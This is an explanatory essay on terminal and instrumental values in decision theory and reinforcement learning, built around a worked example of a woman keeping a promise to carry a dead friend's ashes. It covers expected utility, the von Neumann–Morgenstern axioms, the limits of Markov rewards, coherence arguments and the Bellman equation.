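# Terminal values and instrumental rationality: how formal theories of agency treat ends, means and sacrifices for the dead

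## Ends, means and a promise to a dead friend

Theories of rational agency describe how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between courses of action, decides what to do based on what it wants and believes. Nearly all of them distinguish terminal from instrumental value. A terminal value, or end, is something an agent values for its own sake. Something has instrumental value for an agent if it makes one of the agent's ends more likely. Money has mostly instrumental value, since few people would collect banknotes that bought nothing, while parents who want their child to be well usually want it for no further purpose. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls it an important and presumably indispensable part of practical rationality on almost any view.

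Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses the distinction between ends and means, and writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it from there. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses plastic as its example of a means, because people make it for its usefulness and not because they love making plastic. The distinction fits everyday cases like this one easily, but it fits less well when an agent gives up a great deal for an act that seems to lead to nothing the agent could want. Sacrifices for the dead are among the clearest examples, because the person the agent acts for can no longer gain anything.

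### Penicillin and the sister

Ordinary language blurs the distinction between ends and means because people say they "want" both. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man whose sister has a flesh-eating pneumonia. The man may say that he wants to save her life and also that he wants to give her penicillin, but he wants to give her the drug only because he expects it to save her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

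Yudkowsky first tried to define instrumental values as those desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values as those desirable without any such condition. He then objected that if saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would weep and withhold the drug, so his wish to save her does depend on consequences. Yet it would be strange to conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive because he believed that no black hole would follow. Yudkowsky therefore set English aside and wrote down a very small decision system with four parts.

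| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | the ways things may turn out | sister lives; sister dies |
| Actions | the options open to the agent | give penicillin; do not give it |
| Utility function | a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers | lives: 1; dies: 0 |
| Conditional probabilities | for each action, how likely each outcome is | with penicillin: lives 0.9, dies 0.1; without: lives 0.3, dies 0.7 |

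From these parts the system works out the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the action)

For the two options this gives:

EU(give penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(do not give it) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The system picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the sister gets her penicillin. (The right to write an agent's preferences as numbers at all rests on some axioms about how those preferences hang together.)

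The utility function assigns no number to penicillin itself, so the brother favours the drug only because he believes it makes his sister's recovery more likely. If the two rows of probabilities are swapped, so that he believes the drug does harm, the expected utilities become 0.3 with it and 0.9 without it. His choice reverses, although he cares about the same things as before. The utility function also resolves the puzzle of the black hole, because "The sister recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is just another outcome, with a very low utility. The sister's survival can still count in its favour, but the loss of everything else outweighs it.

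Yudkowsky acknowledged that instrumental values disappear from so simple a system, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return when one adds a network of causes. If some state B tends to bring about C however one arrives at B, a planner who wants C can aim for B first and save a great deal of calculation. B then has instrumental value, but only as a shortcut, and the shortcut sometimes fails. A person who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but won't tear the door off with a steam shovel to do it. Someone who keeps pursuing B when it no longer leads to C is making a mistake, unless B was an end all along.

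The four parts also distinguish utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. Yudkowsky used this distinction against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, and a dead mother has no beliefs to enjoy. The philosopher answers that she must have attached more importance to that decision than to any other. His answer shifts from a claim about which outcomes she valued to the trivial observation that she chose the action she ranked highest. Her choice did depend on a state of her own mind, since she had to imagine her son alive in order to act for that outcome, but she was imagining his survival rather than her own belief in it.

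This refutes one bad argument but leaves the factual question open. Some mother's utility function might really rank outcomes by her own peace of mind, and the arithmetic is consistent with that.

### Hume on reason and the passions

The arithmetic also places no limit on what an agent may prefer. A brother who wanted his sister dead could run the same calculation with the utilities reversed and correctly conclude that he should withhold the drug. The best-known philosophical statement of this neutrality is much older than decision theory. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," using "passions" to mean desires and emotions in general. He argued that reason discovers how causes and effects connect, but that such a connection moves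 nobody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, so the motivation has to come from some passion.

Hume argued that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict reason. He allowed people to call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar who is not there, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he added, the mistake is in the judgement, not the passion. In his most quoted illustration, he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. His next example matters more for the subject of sacrifice. He says it is equally not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

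Hume also anticipated the point about penicillin. He wrote that a person wills the means to some good only because they believe those means will cause it, and becomes indifferent to the means on finding that belief false.

Most formal work on choice adopts this division of labour. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe expected utility maximisation as the most sophisticated and influential form of a Humean approach that weighs all of an agent's ends together. On this approach, someone's wish for leisure may have to give way if professional success matters more to them, but there is no standard outside their own ends for criticising those ends as a whole. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that it is especially common in the social sciences to assume that nobody can reason about final ends. Many philosophers reject this assumption and hold that an end can be well or badly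 founded in its own right.

Hume may not have held the view that is named after him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many interpreters take him to be a sceptic about practical reason altogether, since on his account only beliefs can strictly be unreasonable. It gives an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the only way out is through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume's text gives no ground for calling him unreasonable, whereas a modern theorist of instrumental rationality would call him clearly irrational. "Humean" here means the modern position that ends are given and rationality consists in serving them well.

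### From the desert island to the ashes

Real people don't come with a written-out utility function, as the penicillin example does. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry edited by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, leaves open whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and says that the values they do have often contradict each other and change over a lifetime. Yudkowsky was no more confident. People cannot directly inspect the network that connects what they want to why they want it, and he called reconstructing it an error-prone sort of archaeology. He recommended asking hypothetical questions such as "Would you still do this if that were so?" to test whether a person still wants something when one of its consequences is taken away.

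Promises suit this treatment because many of the reasons for keeping one lie in the consequences. The other person is counting on the promise, and people who hear that it was broken will trust the promiser less. Most of these reasons disappear if the promise was made in private to someone who has since died.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart used a promise to a dying friend to defend what he called extreme utilitarianism, the doctrine that each action is right or wrong according to its own consequences. On this doctrine, rules such as "keep promises" are only rules of thumb. Smart (1956) presented the case in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* and said it had already been much discussed. In it, he has promised a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will see the friend's fortune go to a jockey club. After Smart is rescued, he controls the money and decides that a hospital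 could do more good with it.

Smart thought that he ought to give it to the hospital. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken the general faith in promises, which is a utilitarian's usual reason for keeping one. He admitted that breaking it would slightly weaken his own habit of keeping promises, and that he would have to lie, against his inclinations, whenever someone asked what the dead man had wanted. He was also pretty sure that in practice he would keep the promise, but he attributed this to moral habit and set it aside, since he was asking what he ought to do. When he retold the story in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), he replaced the friend with a dying man who had a hoard of gold, made the hospital's need an X-ray machine, and left out the inner tensions.

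Smart openly addressed his argument to benevolent readers, people who already wanted human happiness. He accepted that he could not persuade someone who was not confused but had different ultimate attitudes. He granted that a person can have a favourable attitude to anything, even a rule, though he thought such attitudes smacked of superstition. His case for the hospital is therefore strong against anyone who keeps promises for the sake of the general good, but it gives no reason to a survivor for whom keeping faith with a dead friend is itself an end. That survivor acts rationally, in the instrumental sense, by paying the jockey club. Smart's prediction about his own conduct does not settle which kind of person he was, because someone might pay the club out of habit or because keeping the promise is an end for him.

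A variant of Smart's story fits the subject of sacrifice better, because the person who keeps the promise bears the loss, rather than hospital patients. Ada promised her dying friend Ben that she would carry his ashes to his home village. The journey will cost her 10,000 of her own money. Nobody else knows about the promise, and Ben has no relatives. Ada believes that death is the end. She could leave the ashes where they are and keep the money, but she makes the journey.

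Each of these facts rules out an easy explanation. Because the promise is secret, she gains no reputation by keeping it and loses none by breaking it. Because there are no kin, she has no grieving family to comfort. Her belief about death matters because of a distinction Yudkowsky drew between disputes over facts and disputes over ends. Two people who disagree about whether a gun ban would reduce crime may agree that crime is bad, and better evidence could in principle settle their dispute. If Ada thought that Ben was watching, or that she would meet him again, a critic could treat her journey as a factual mistake of the kind Hume allowed reason to correct. She believes neither, so the critic has to look for a different error.

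In the four-part system, the ashes case is almost the reverse of the penicillin case. There, the brother's utilities were obvious, and the decision depended on what the drug would probably do. Ada can be nearly certain what each of her options will lead to. If she travels, the ashes will reach the village and she will be 10,000 poorer; if she stays at home, she will keep the money but the ashes won't get there. Her choice depends on her utility function, and on whether the outcomes are described in enough detail for the function to distinguish them as she does.

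The first question is whether the theory can represent Ada's end at all. If its outcomes record only her bank balance and state of mind, they leave out Ben, the village and the promise, and the promise is also already in the past when she acts. Even if the theory can represent her end, we may not need to attribute it to her. Other ends might explain the journey. Perhaps she wants to relieve her guilt or protect her habit of keeping her word, along the lines of the drawbacks that Smart admitted.

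An onlooker has a harder task than Ada, because someone who learned only that a woman had spent 10,000 to take an urn to a distant village would have to infer her end from the act. Loyalty to Ben, a horror of breaking promises and a mistaken belief in ghosts would all fit. An onlooker who inferred the end correctly could still judge the end itself. On the Humean view there may be nothing to judge if Ada's beliefs and her choice of means are sound, while other philosophers would ask what makes the resting place of a dead man's ashes worth 10,000 to anyone. Another reasoner, who never knew Ben and would have kept the money, might recognise the end as Ada's and do nothing about it, respect it by giving it some weight because it is hers, or come to share it and itself want the ashes in the village.

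## How a utility function represents what an agent values for its own sake

The brother's utilities were given in the penicillin example, but Ada has only preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences that satisfy four conditions, called axioms. Their theorem is the usual justification for saying that an agent has a utility function.

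### The four axioms and the theorem

The theorem deals with preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any spread of probabilities over outcomes, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. A ≿ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms in this notation:

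| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a preference as it was | For 0 < p < 1: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C |
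| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 with pA + (1−p)C ~ B |

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or to like them equally, so someone with no view on how an apple compares with a banana violates it. For independence, suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana and may flip one of two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Heads wins an apple on the first coin and a banana on the second, while tails wins chocolate on both. Independence requires the person to pick the first coin, however likely heads is.

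The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that:

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≿ B

u(lottery) = sum over its outcomes of probability × u(outcome)

The second line is the expected utility formula from the penicillin case. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never calculates anything. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, gives a function that fits the preferences equally well, but the function is otherwise unique. Temperature scales can be converted in the same way. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a figure such as 4.3 means nothing by itself, and that two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same ordering.

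The axioms restrict the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their content, so the formal theory keeps Hume's neutrality about ends. Yudkowsky illustrates this with pizza toppings in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. There are at least six consistent ways to rank them, and logic alone can't show that an ideally rational agent must like pineapple more than mushroom. Nor can it show that such an agent must prefer money to a kept promise, or the reverse. An agent who wanted every promise to the dead broken could also satisfy all four axioms.

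### Putting a number on Ada's promise

Ada's case has four outcomes if we record only whether she keeps the promise and whether she keeps the 10,000. In the best outcome she keeps both, perhaps because a neighbour drives her and the urn to the village for free. In the worst she keeps neither, because she stays at home and a thief takes the money. Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

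That leaves the two outcomes she actually has to choose between. Suppose someone offers her either the certainty of "promise kept, money lost" or a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. If p is 0.99 she takes the lottery, and if p is 0.1 she refuses it. By continuity there is a value of p at which she is indifferent, and we can suppose that for Ada it is 0.7. Then:

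u(promise kept, money lost) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The same procedure for "promise broken, money kept" gives another point of indifference. If it is 0.3, that outcome's utility is 0.3. The figures are invented, but the theorem justifies the method.

| | Money kept | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 1 | 0.7 |
| Promise broken | 0.3 | 0 |

Ada prefers the journey because 0.7 is more than 0.3. We could have learned that much by asking her, without any lotteries. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that completeness and transitivity are enough to number a countable set of outcomes in order of preference. The lotteries add information about size. Keeping the promise raises Ada's utility by 0.7 whether or not she has the money, and keeping the money raises it by 0.3 whether or not she has kept the promise. The promise therefore matters to her a little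 over twice as much as the 10,000 does, and that ratio stays the same however we rescale the numbers. (The theorem does not require the two amounts to add up so neatly. That comes from the figures chosen here.)

The table also shows how to test whether an agent values something as an end: change only that feature of the outcome and see whether the agent's utility changes. Ada's utility changes when we vary only whether she keeps the promise, so keeping it is one of her ends. Penicillin is not an end for the brother, since he doesn't care whether his sister recovers with the drug or without it. The test works only if the outcomes let us vary one feature at a time. If Ada sleeps better in every outcome in which she keeps the promise, and only in those, we can't tell from the table which of the two she values for its own sake.

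Accepting the figure 0.7 also commits Ada to taking the lottery if its odds are slightly better than 0.7, and so to running a risk of nearly 30% of failing Ben for the chance to save her money. She may not like that, and some mourners would refuse any such gamble, however small the risk. They violate continuity, because no mixture that includes a chance of a broken promise is as good to them as a promise certainly kept. They plainly value keeping the promise as an end, but a single number is the wrong way to represent how they value it. Bowling and colleagues mention that Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one.

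### Why the outcomes have to be histories

"Promise kept" is an odd thing to list as an outcome, because we can't tell from the village whether anyone promised anything. Imagine two worlds that are now exactly alike, including Ada's memories. In the first, Ada promised Ben that she would take his ashes to the village. In the second, Ben died before she reached the hospital, and grief has since left her with a false memory of having promised. A utility function that depends only on the present state must assign the two worlds the same number, both now and after Ada has taken the ashes to the village. Ada can't tell which world she is in and would make the journey in both, but if she values keeping her word to Ben, only the journey in the first world achieves that.

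Letting utility depend on whole histories, including the past, solves this problem. Yudkowsky's small system already did this for the future when it treated the sister's recovery and the later black hole as one outcome. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows the past to be included too because it does not specify what an outcome is, so the theory can represent what Ada values for its own sake.

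Building utility out of scores for momentary states causes problems. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually takes this approach. Its standard reward function is "Markov", meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the latest state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent maximises the expected sum of these rewards, often with a discount factor γ that gives later ones less weight. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising a sum of this kind.

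A two-step version of Ada's story shows the difficulty. At Ben's bedside she either promises or says nothing. Later she is at home with the urn and 10,000, and she either travels or stays. Suppose that the description of her at home leaves out what she said at the bedside. She prefers to travel if she promised, and to stay if she didn't. A Markov reward r would have to satisfy both of these lines:

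r(promise) + γ × r(travel) > r(promise) + γ × r(stay), so r(travel) > r(stay)

r(silence) + γ × r(stay) > r(silence) + γ × r(travel), so r(stay) > r(travel)

No numbers can do this, because the first step adds the same amount to both sides of each line. That amount cancels, which removes the promise from the comparison.

### What rewards can and cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved a general result of this type in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a reward function. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Ada's two-step story is a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of task, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function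 can express.

One of the paper's examples involves no memory. There are two states and two actions, like two rooms that each have a red and a blue button. The acceptable policies are the two that press a different button in each room. If both are optimal, then either button is optimal in either room, so pressing red in both rooms must also be optimal. No reward function can therefore make only the acceptable policies optimal. A reward function fails in a similar way to express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

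Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment, and constructs one if it can. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Another of their theorems shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even when no single reward function works in all of them.

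These results show that the reward hypothesis fails on one reading, but they don't say exactly when it holds. Bowling and colleagues settled that by starting from preferences over histories. With the four axioms alone, the hypothesis is true in a weak sense. One can define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

r(step, given history) = u(history followed by step) − u(history)

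But an agent that wanted to compute this reward might need a complete memory of everything that had happened to it. For a Markov reward, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a first step t followed by lottery A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for every step t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1

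Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two prospects may shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step. The red and blue buttons violate the fifth axiom. Ada does too, because she prefers travelling to staying after "promise" but prefers staying after "silence". She can still satisfy the four original axioms, so her loyalty to Ben is an orderly preference that this popular representation cannot express.

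Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), noted that if a goal is a fixed way of acting in each state, the reward hypothesis is trivially true, because the reward can be +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for anything else. (A similar trick lies behind the charge that redescribing outcomes can make any act rational.) When they treated goals as preferences instead, they found that summed rewards were not always enough, even for preferences without memory, and that they needed a second signal that multiplies later rewards. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), derived exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent would be able to do. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, in *Three Dogmas of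 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argued that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward is accepting all five axioms and should ask whether the goal obeys them.

### Putting the past into the state

Ada's case has a simple repair. We add one entry to the description of her at home, which records whether she promised. The reward can then depend on that entry, and with no discounting the following values work:

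| History | Reward for where the ashes are | Reward for the money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, then travelled | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Promised, then stayed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Said nothing, then travelled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Said nothing, then stayed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the table, we assume that without a promise Ada would not mind where the ashes lie. The reward is now Markov because it depends only on the present state, and it matches the utilities from the lotteries.

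A general version of this device is the reward machine, a small automaton that runs beside the environment, which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe in *Reward Machines* (2020). When something relevant happens, the automaton moves to a new state, which determines the rewards the agent gets. Ada's automaton would need one state for "no promise outstanding" and another for "promise outstanding". Rewards that depend on history in the original environment become Markov once the environment's state is combined with the automaton's. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses this fact by adding a perfect record of the automaton to a learning agent's observations.

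The automaton's memory is limited because it has a finite number of states. It can recognize any pattern of events that a regular expression describes, but it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place. It can track one promise or ten, but an agent that might make any number of promises, and wanted to keep exactly as many as it had made, would need unbounded memory.

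Keeping the entire past would remove that limit, but the number of histories grows very fast. If one yes-or-no event happens each day, there are over a million possible histories after 20 days. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because this growth makes it unclear whether an agent could learn them. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the past an agent needs for problems with a fixed end date. Two histories can share an entry if they lead to the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every plan for what comes next, and this remains so after any further step. Under his conditions, the result is the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step planning. Histories in which Ben asked on a Tuesday can share an entry with those in which he asked on a Wednesday, because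 the day makes no difference to Ada, but histories with and without the promise need separate entries because she ranks the journey differently in each.

Whoever builds the model must also know beforehand that promises matter. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the desire to keep a promise as an example of what reward functions cannot easily express unless the modeller chooses carefully what to include in the state. They also warn about the opposite remedy, a utility function that can range over any history. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a sensible explanation is that they like apples more. But a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, and 0 to everything else, fits just as well. A theory flexible enough to represent loyalty to the dead can represent almost anything, so it does little to help an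 observer work out which end an agent has.

### The ashes arriving and the belief that they have arrived

The extra entry in Ada's state has to record the promise itself. If it recorded only her memory of promising, the false memory in the second world would produce the same entry. The same distinction applies to the end of the journey, where Ada might value the ashes being in the village or value believing that they are there.

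Yudkowsky's reply to the claim that everyone is selfish distinguishes utility from expected utility. He called the philosopher's move from expected utility back to utility a "type error", a mistake that a strict programming language would reject. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses quotation marks to explain how an agent can aim at something outside its own head. An agent must represent something to aim at it, so Ada's mind contains the sentence "the ashes are in the village". She would be aiming at a belief only if her utility function gave higher utility to a future in which her mind contains that sentence, whether or not it is true.

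The two ends lead to different choices. Suppose someone offers Ada a free pill that would give her a vivid and permanent memory of having made the journey. If she values only the belief and the money, the pill gives her everything she wants, and its utility on her scale is 1. If she values what happens to the ashes, taking the pill amounts to breaking the promise and keeping the money, and its utility is 0.3, below the 0.7 of the journey. Both versions of Ada satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so only choices like this one could show which version she is.

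Some formal theories blur the difference. In the main version of their account, Bowling and colleagues define a history as a sequence of the agent's own observations and actions. Suppose Ada pays a courier to take the urn and receives a photograph of it in the village. Her history is the same whether the photograph is genuine or a perfect forgery, so a preference over such histories cannot rank one case above the other. In a second version, the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. A designer who can see the village can tell the two cases apart. An outcome must therefore include more than the agent's experience to represent an end like Ada's.

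### Must a rational agent have a utility function?

The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 exist only if Ada's preferences obey the axioms. The claim that a rational agent's preferences must obey them needs a separate argument, and the best known is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. Yudkowsky's example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a person whose preferences between cities run in a circle, which transitivity rules out. Wherever they are, they would rather be in the next city, so they keep paying for taxis and never settle anywhere.

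Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose that Ada cannot compare the journey with the money, instead of ranking the journey higher. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding 100 to one option would not make her prefer it. She starts with her 10,000 and no plans. She books the journey, since she doesn't prefer staying at home. Then she cancels it and loses a deposit of 100, since she doesn't prefer the journey to staying at home with 9,900 either. She ends up at home with 100 less than she started with, which she herself considers worse. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used a money pump to argue for completeness in 2022, and then relied on completeness to argue for the other three axioms.

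The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the wider conclusion in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems supposedly showing that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue strategies worse than others open to it. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise his argument, an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Ada gave up staying at home with 10,000 when she booked, so under this rule she cannot cancel and stay at home with 9,900, and she makes the journey. Sami Petersen later formalised this rule and argued that an agent that follows it is safe from money pumps.

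Some critics thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem says that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour must have a particular kind of consistency, and such theorems exist. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* added that the case against completeness, and against other ways of setting up such arguments, needed to be stronger. Neither reply shows by itself that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose out. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the more modest view that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely.

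Defenders of completeness can still object that Thornley's rule depends on past choices. Gustafsson relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options that lie ahead. Ada's rule violates this principle, since whether she may cancel depends on what she gave up earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the principle. It is also awkward to use against Ada in particular, because a person who cares about keeping promises already thinks that the past bears on what to do now. However, an agent whose utilities range over histories can hold this view without violating separability, as long as each outcome at the end of the tree includes the path that led there. Her loyalty is therefore compatible with the principle, which rules out only the use of a backward-looking rule to make up for missing preferences.

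Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that some values are too different in kind to be measured on one scale. Their example is a person who can either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two and yet not regard them as equally good. They cite experiments in which people showed such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates human preferences. They add that many utility functions would take impossibly long to maximise, so even an agent with complete preferences might do better not to try.

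One alternative is to represent an agent by several utility functions, an approach that *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) traces through earlier work on the axioms. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. An undecided Ada might have one function that gives a weight of 0.7 to keeping the promise and 0.3 to keeping the money, and another that reverses the weights. One function ranks making the journey above not making it and the other ranks it below, so she has no preference between them.

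This approach has an odd consequence. Suppose Ada could post half of the ashes for 5,500, and suppose that half a promise counts for half and each unit of money counts equally. Her first function gives this compromise 0.485 and her second gives it 0.465. Tossing a coin between making the journey and staying at home has an expected utility of 0.5 on both, so she prefers the coin toss to the compromise. But she doesn't prefer either of its two possible results to the compromise. The principle of Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) forbids such a preference. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore also have to give up one of these two principles, though both look reasonable.

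The undecided Ada still values keeping the promise as an end. When the money is the same, both of her utility functions rank a kept promise above a broken one, so she prefers to keep it. But her preferences don't settle whether keeping it is worth 10,000, so neither making the journey nor staying at home would go against them.

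## How an action gets its value from an end

Ada assigns utilities to outcomes, but she can't choose an outcome directly. If she wants the ashes in the village, she has to buy a ticket, pack the urn and board a bus, and she values these acts only for the outcome they lead to.

### Working backwards from the village

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes a shopper who wants chocolate and works backward to needing car keys. The supermarket has chocolate, the shopper can drive there, driving requires being in the car, and opening the car door requires a key, so the shopper pockets the keys. When the shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, every step in the plan becomes pointless at once. The shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

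When the links are uncertain, each one passes back only part of the value. Suppose that Ben came from another country and that Ada's journey has two stages. She flies to the capital, with a 0.9 chance of arriving with the urn, since airlines sometimes lose luggage. From there a bus crosses the mountains to the village, and it gets through with probability 0.8. She pays the whole 10,000 before she leaves and gets nothing back if she fails. Her utilities are the ones we derived from lotteries: 0.7 for keeping the promise and losing the money, 0.3 for the reverse, and 0 for losing both. The calculation starts at the village and moves back towards her front door:

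value of reaching the village = 0.7

value of being in the capital = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

value of setting out = 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.504

value of staying at home = 0.3

Setting out has the higher value, so Ada goes. She has no interest in the capital itself, but being there with the urn is worth 0.56 to her, and all of that value comes from the village.

### The Bellman equation

The American mathematician Richard Bellman gave this procedure a general form in the 1950s. The Bellman equation defines the value of any situation in terms of the situations that may follow it:

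V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ada's journey |
|---|---|---|
| s | the present state | in the capital with the urn, having promised |
| a | an action open to the agent in that state | taking the bus |
| r(s, a) | the reward for taking action a in state s | 0 for every step on the way |
| s′ | a state that may come next | the village, or a blocked road |
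| P(s′ given s, a) | the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s | 0.8 for the village |
| γ | a discount factor from 0 to 1 that shrinks later value | 1, since she doesn't mind when the ashes arrive |
| V(s) | the value of state s to an agent that always chooses best from then on | 0.56 for the capital |

V appears on both sides because the value of each state depends on the values of the states after it. Ada's journey ends, so this isn't circular in her case. At the last stage, V is the utility of the history that led there, and she can work backwards from that to the earlier values. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, values each branch of a decision tree in the same way, by the highest expected utility the agent could get from that point on.

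The words "max over a" mean that only the best available action counts. Suppose a boat also goes to the village and gets through with probability 0.5. Taking it from the capital is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is less than the bus is worth, so the boat adds nothing to the value of the capital. But if the company cancels the bus before Ada leaves home, the value of the capital falls to 0.35 and the value of setting out to 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. That is still slightly more than 0.3, so she goes, though without the boat she would have stayed at home.

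Ada could have reached her first decision without giving the capital any value. She could treat "make the journey" as one action that succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which again gives 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504. Yudkowsky's four-part system works like this, so instrumental values do not appear in it. Working backwards gives the same answer but can save a lot of effort. A planner who chooses between two actions at each of ten steps has 1,024 sequences to compare. If the planner could be in only five places at each step, there are 50 places to value and 100 actions to evaluate, because each place's value can be reused in every plan that passes through it. Human planners also use cruder shortcuts, such as ruling out every plan that begins with shooting themselves in the foot, which is Yudkowsky's example.

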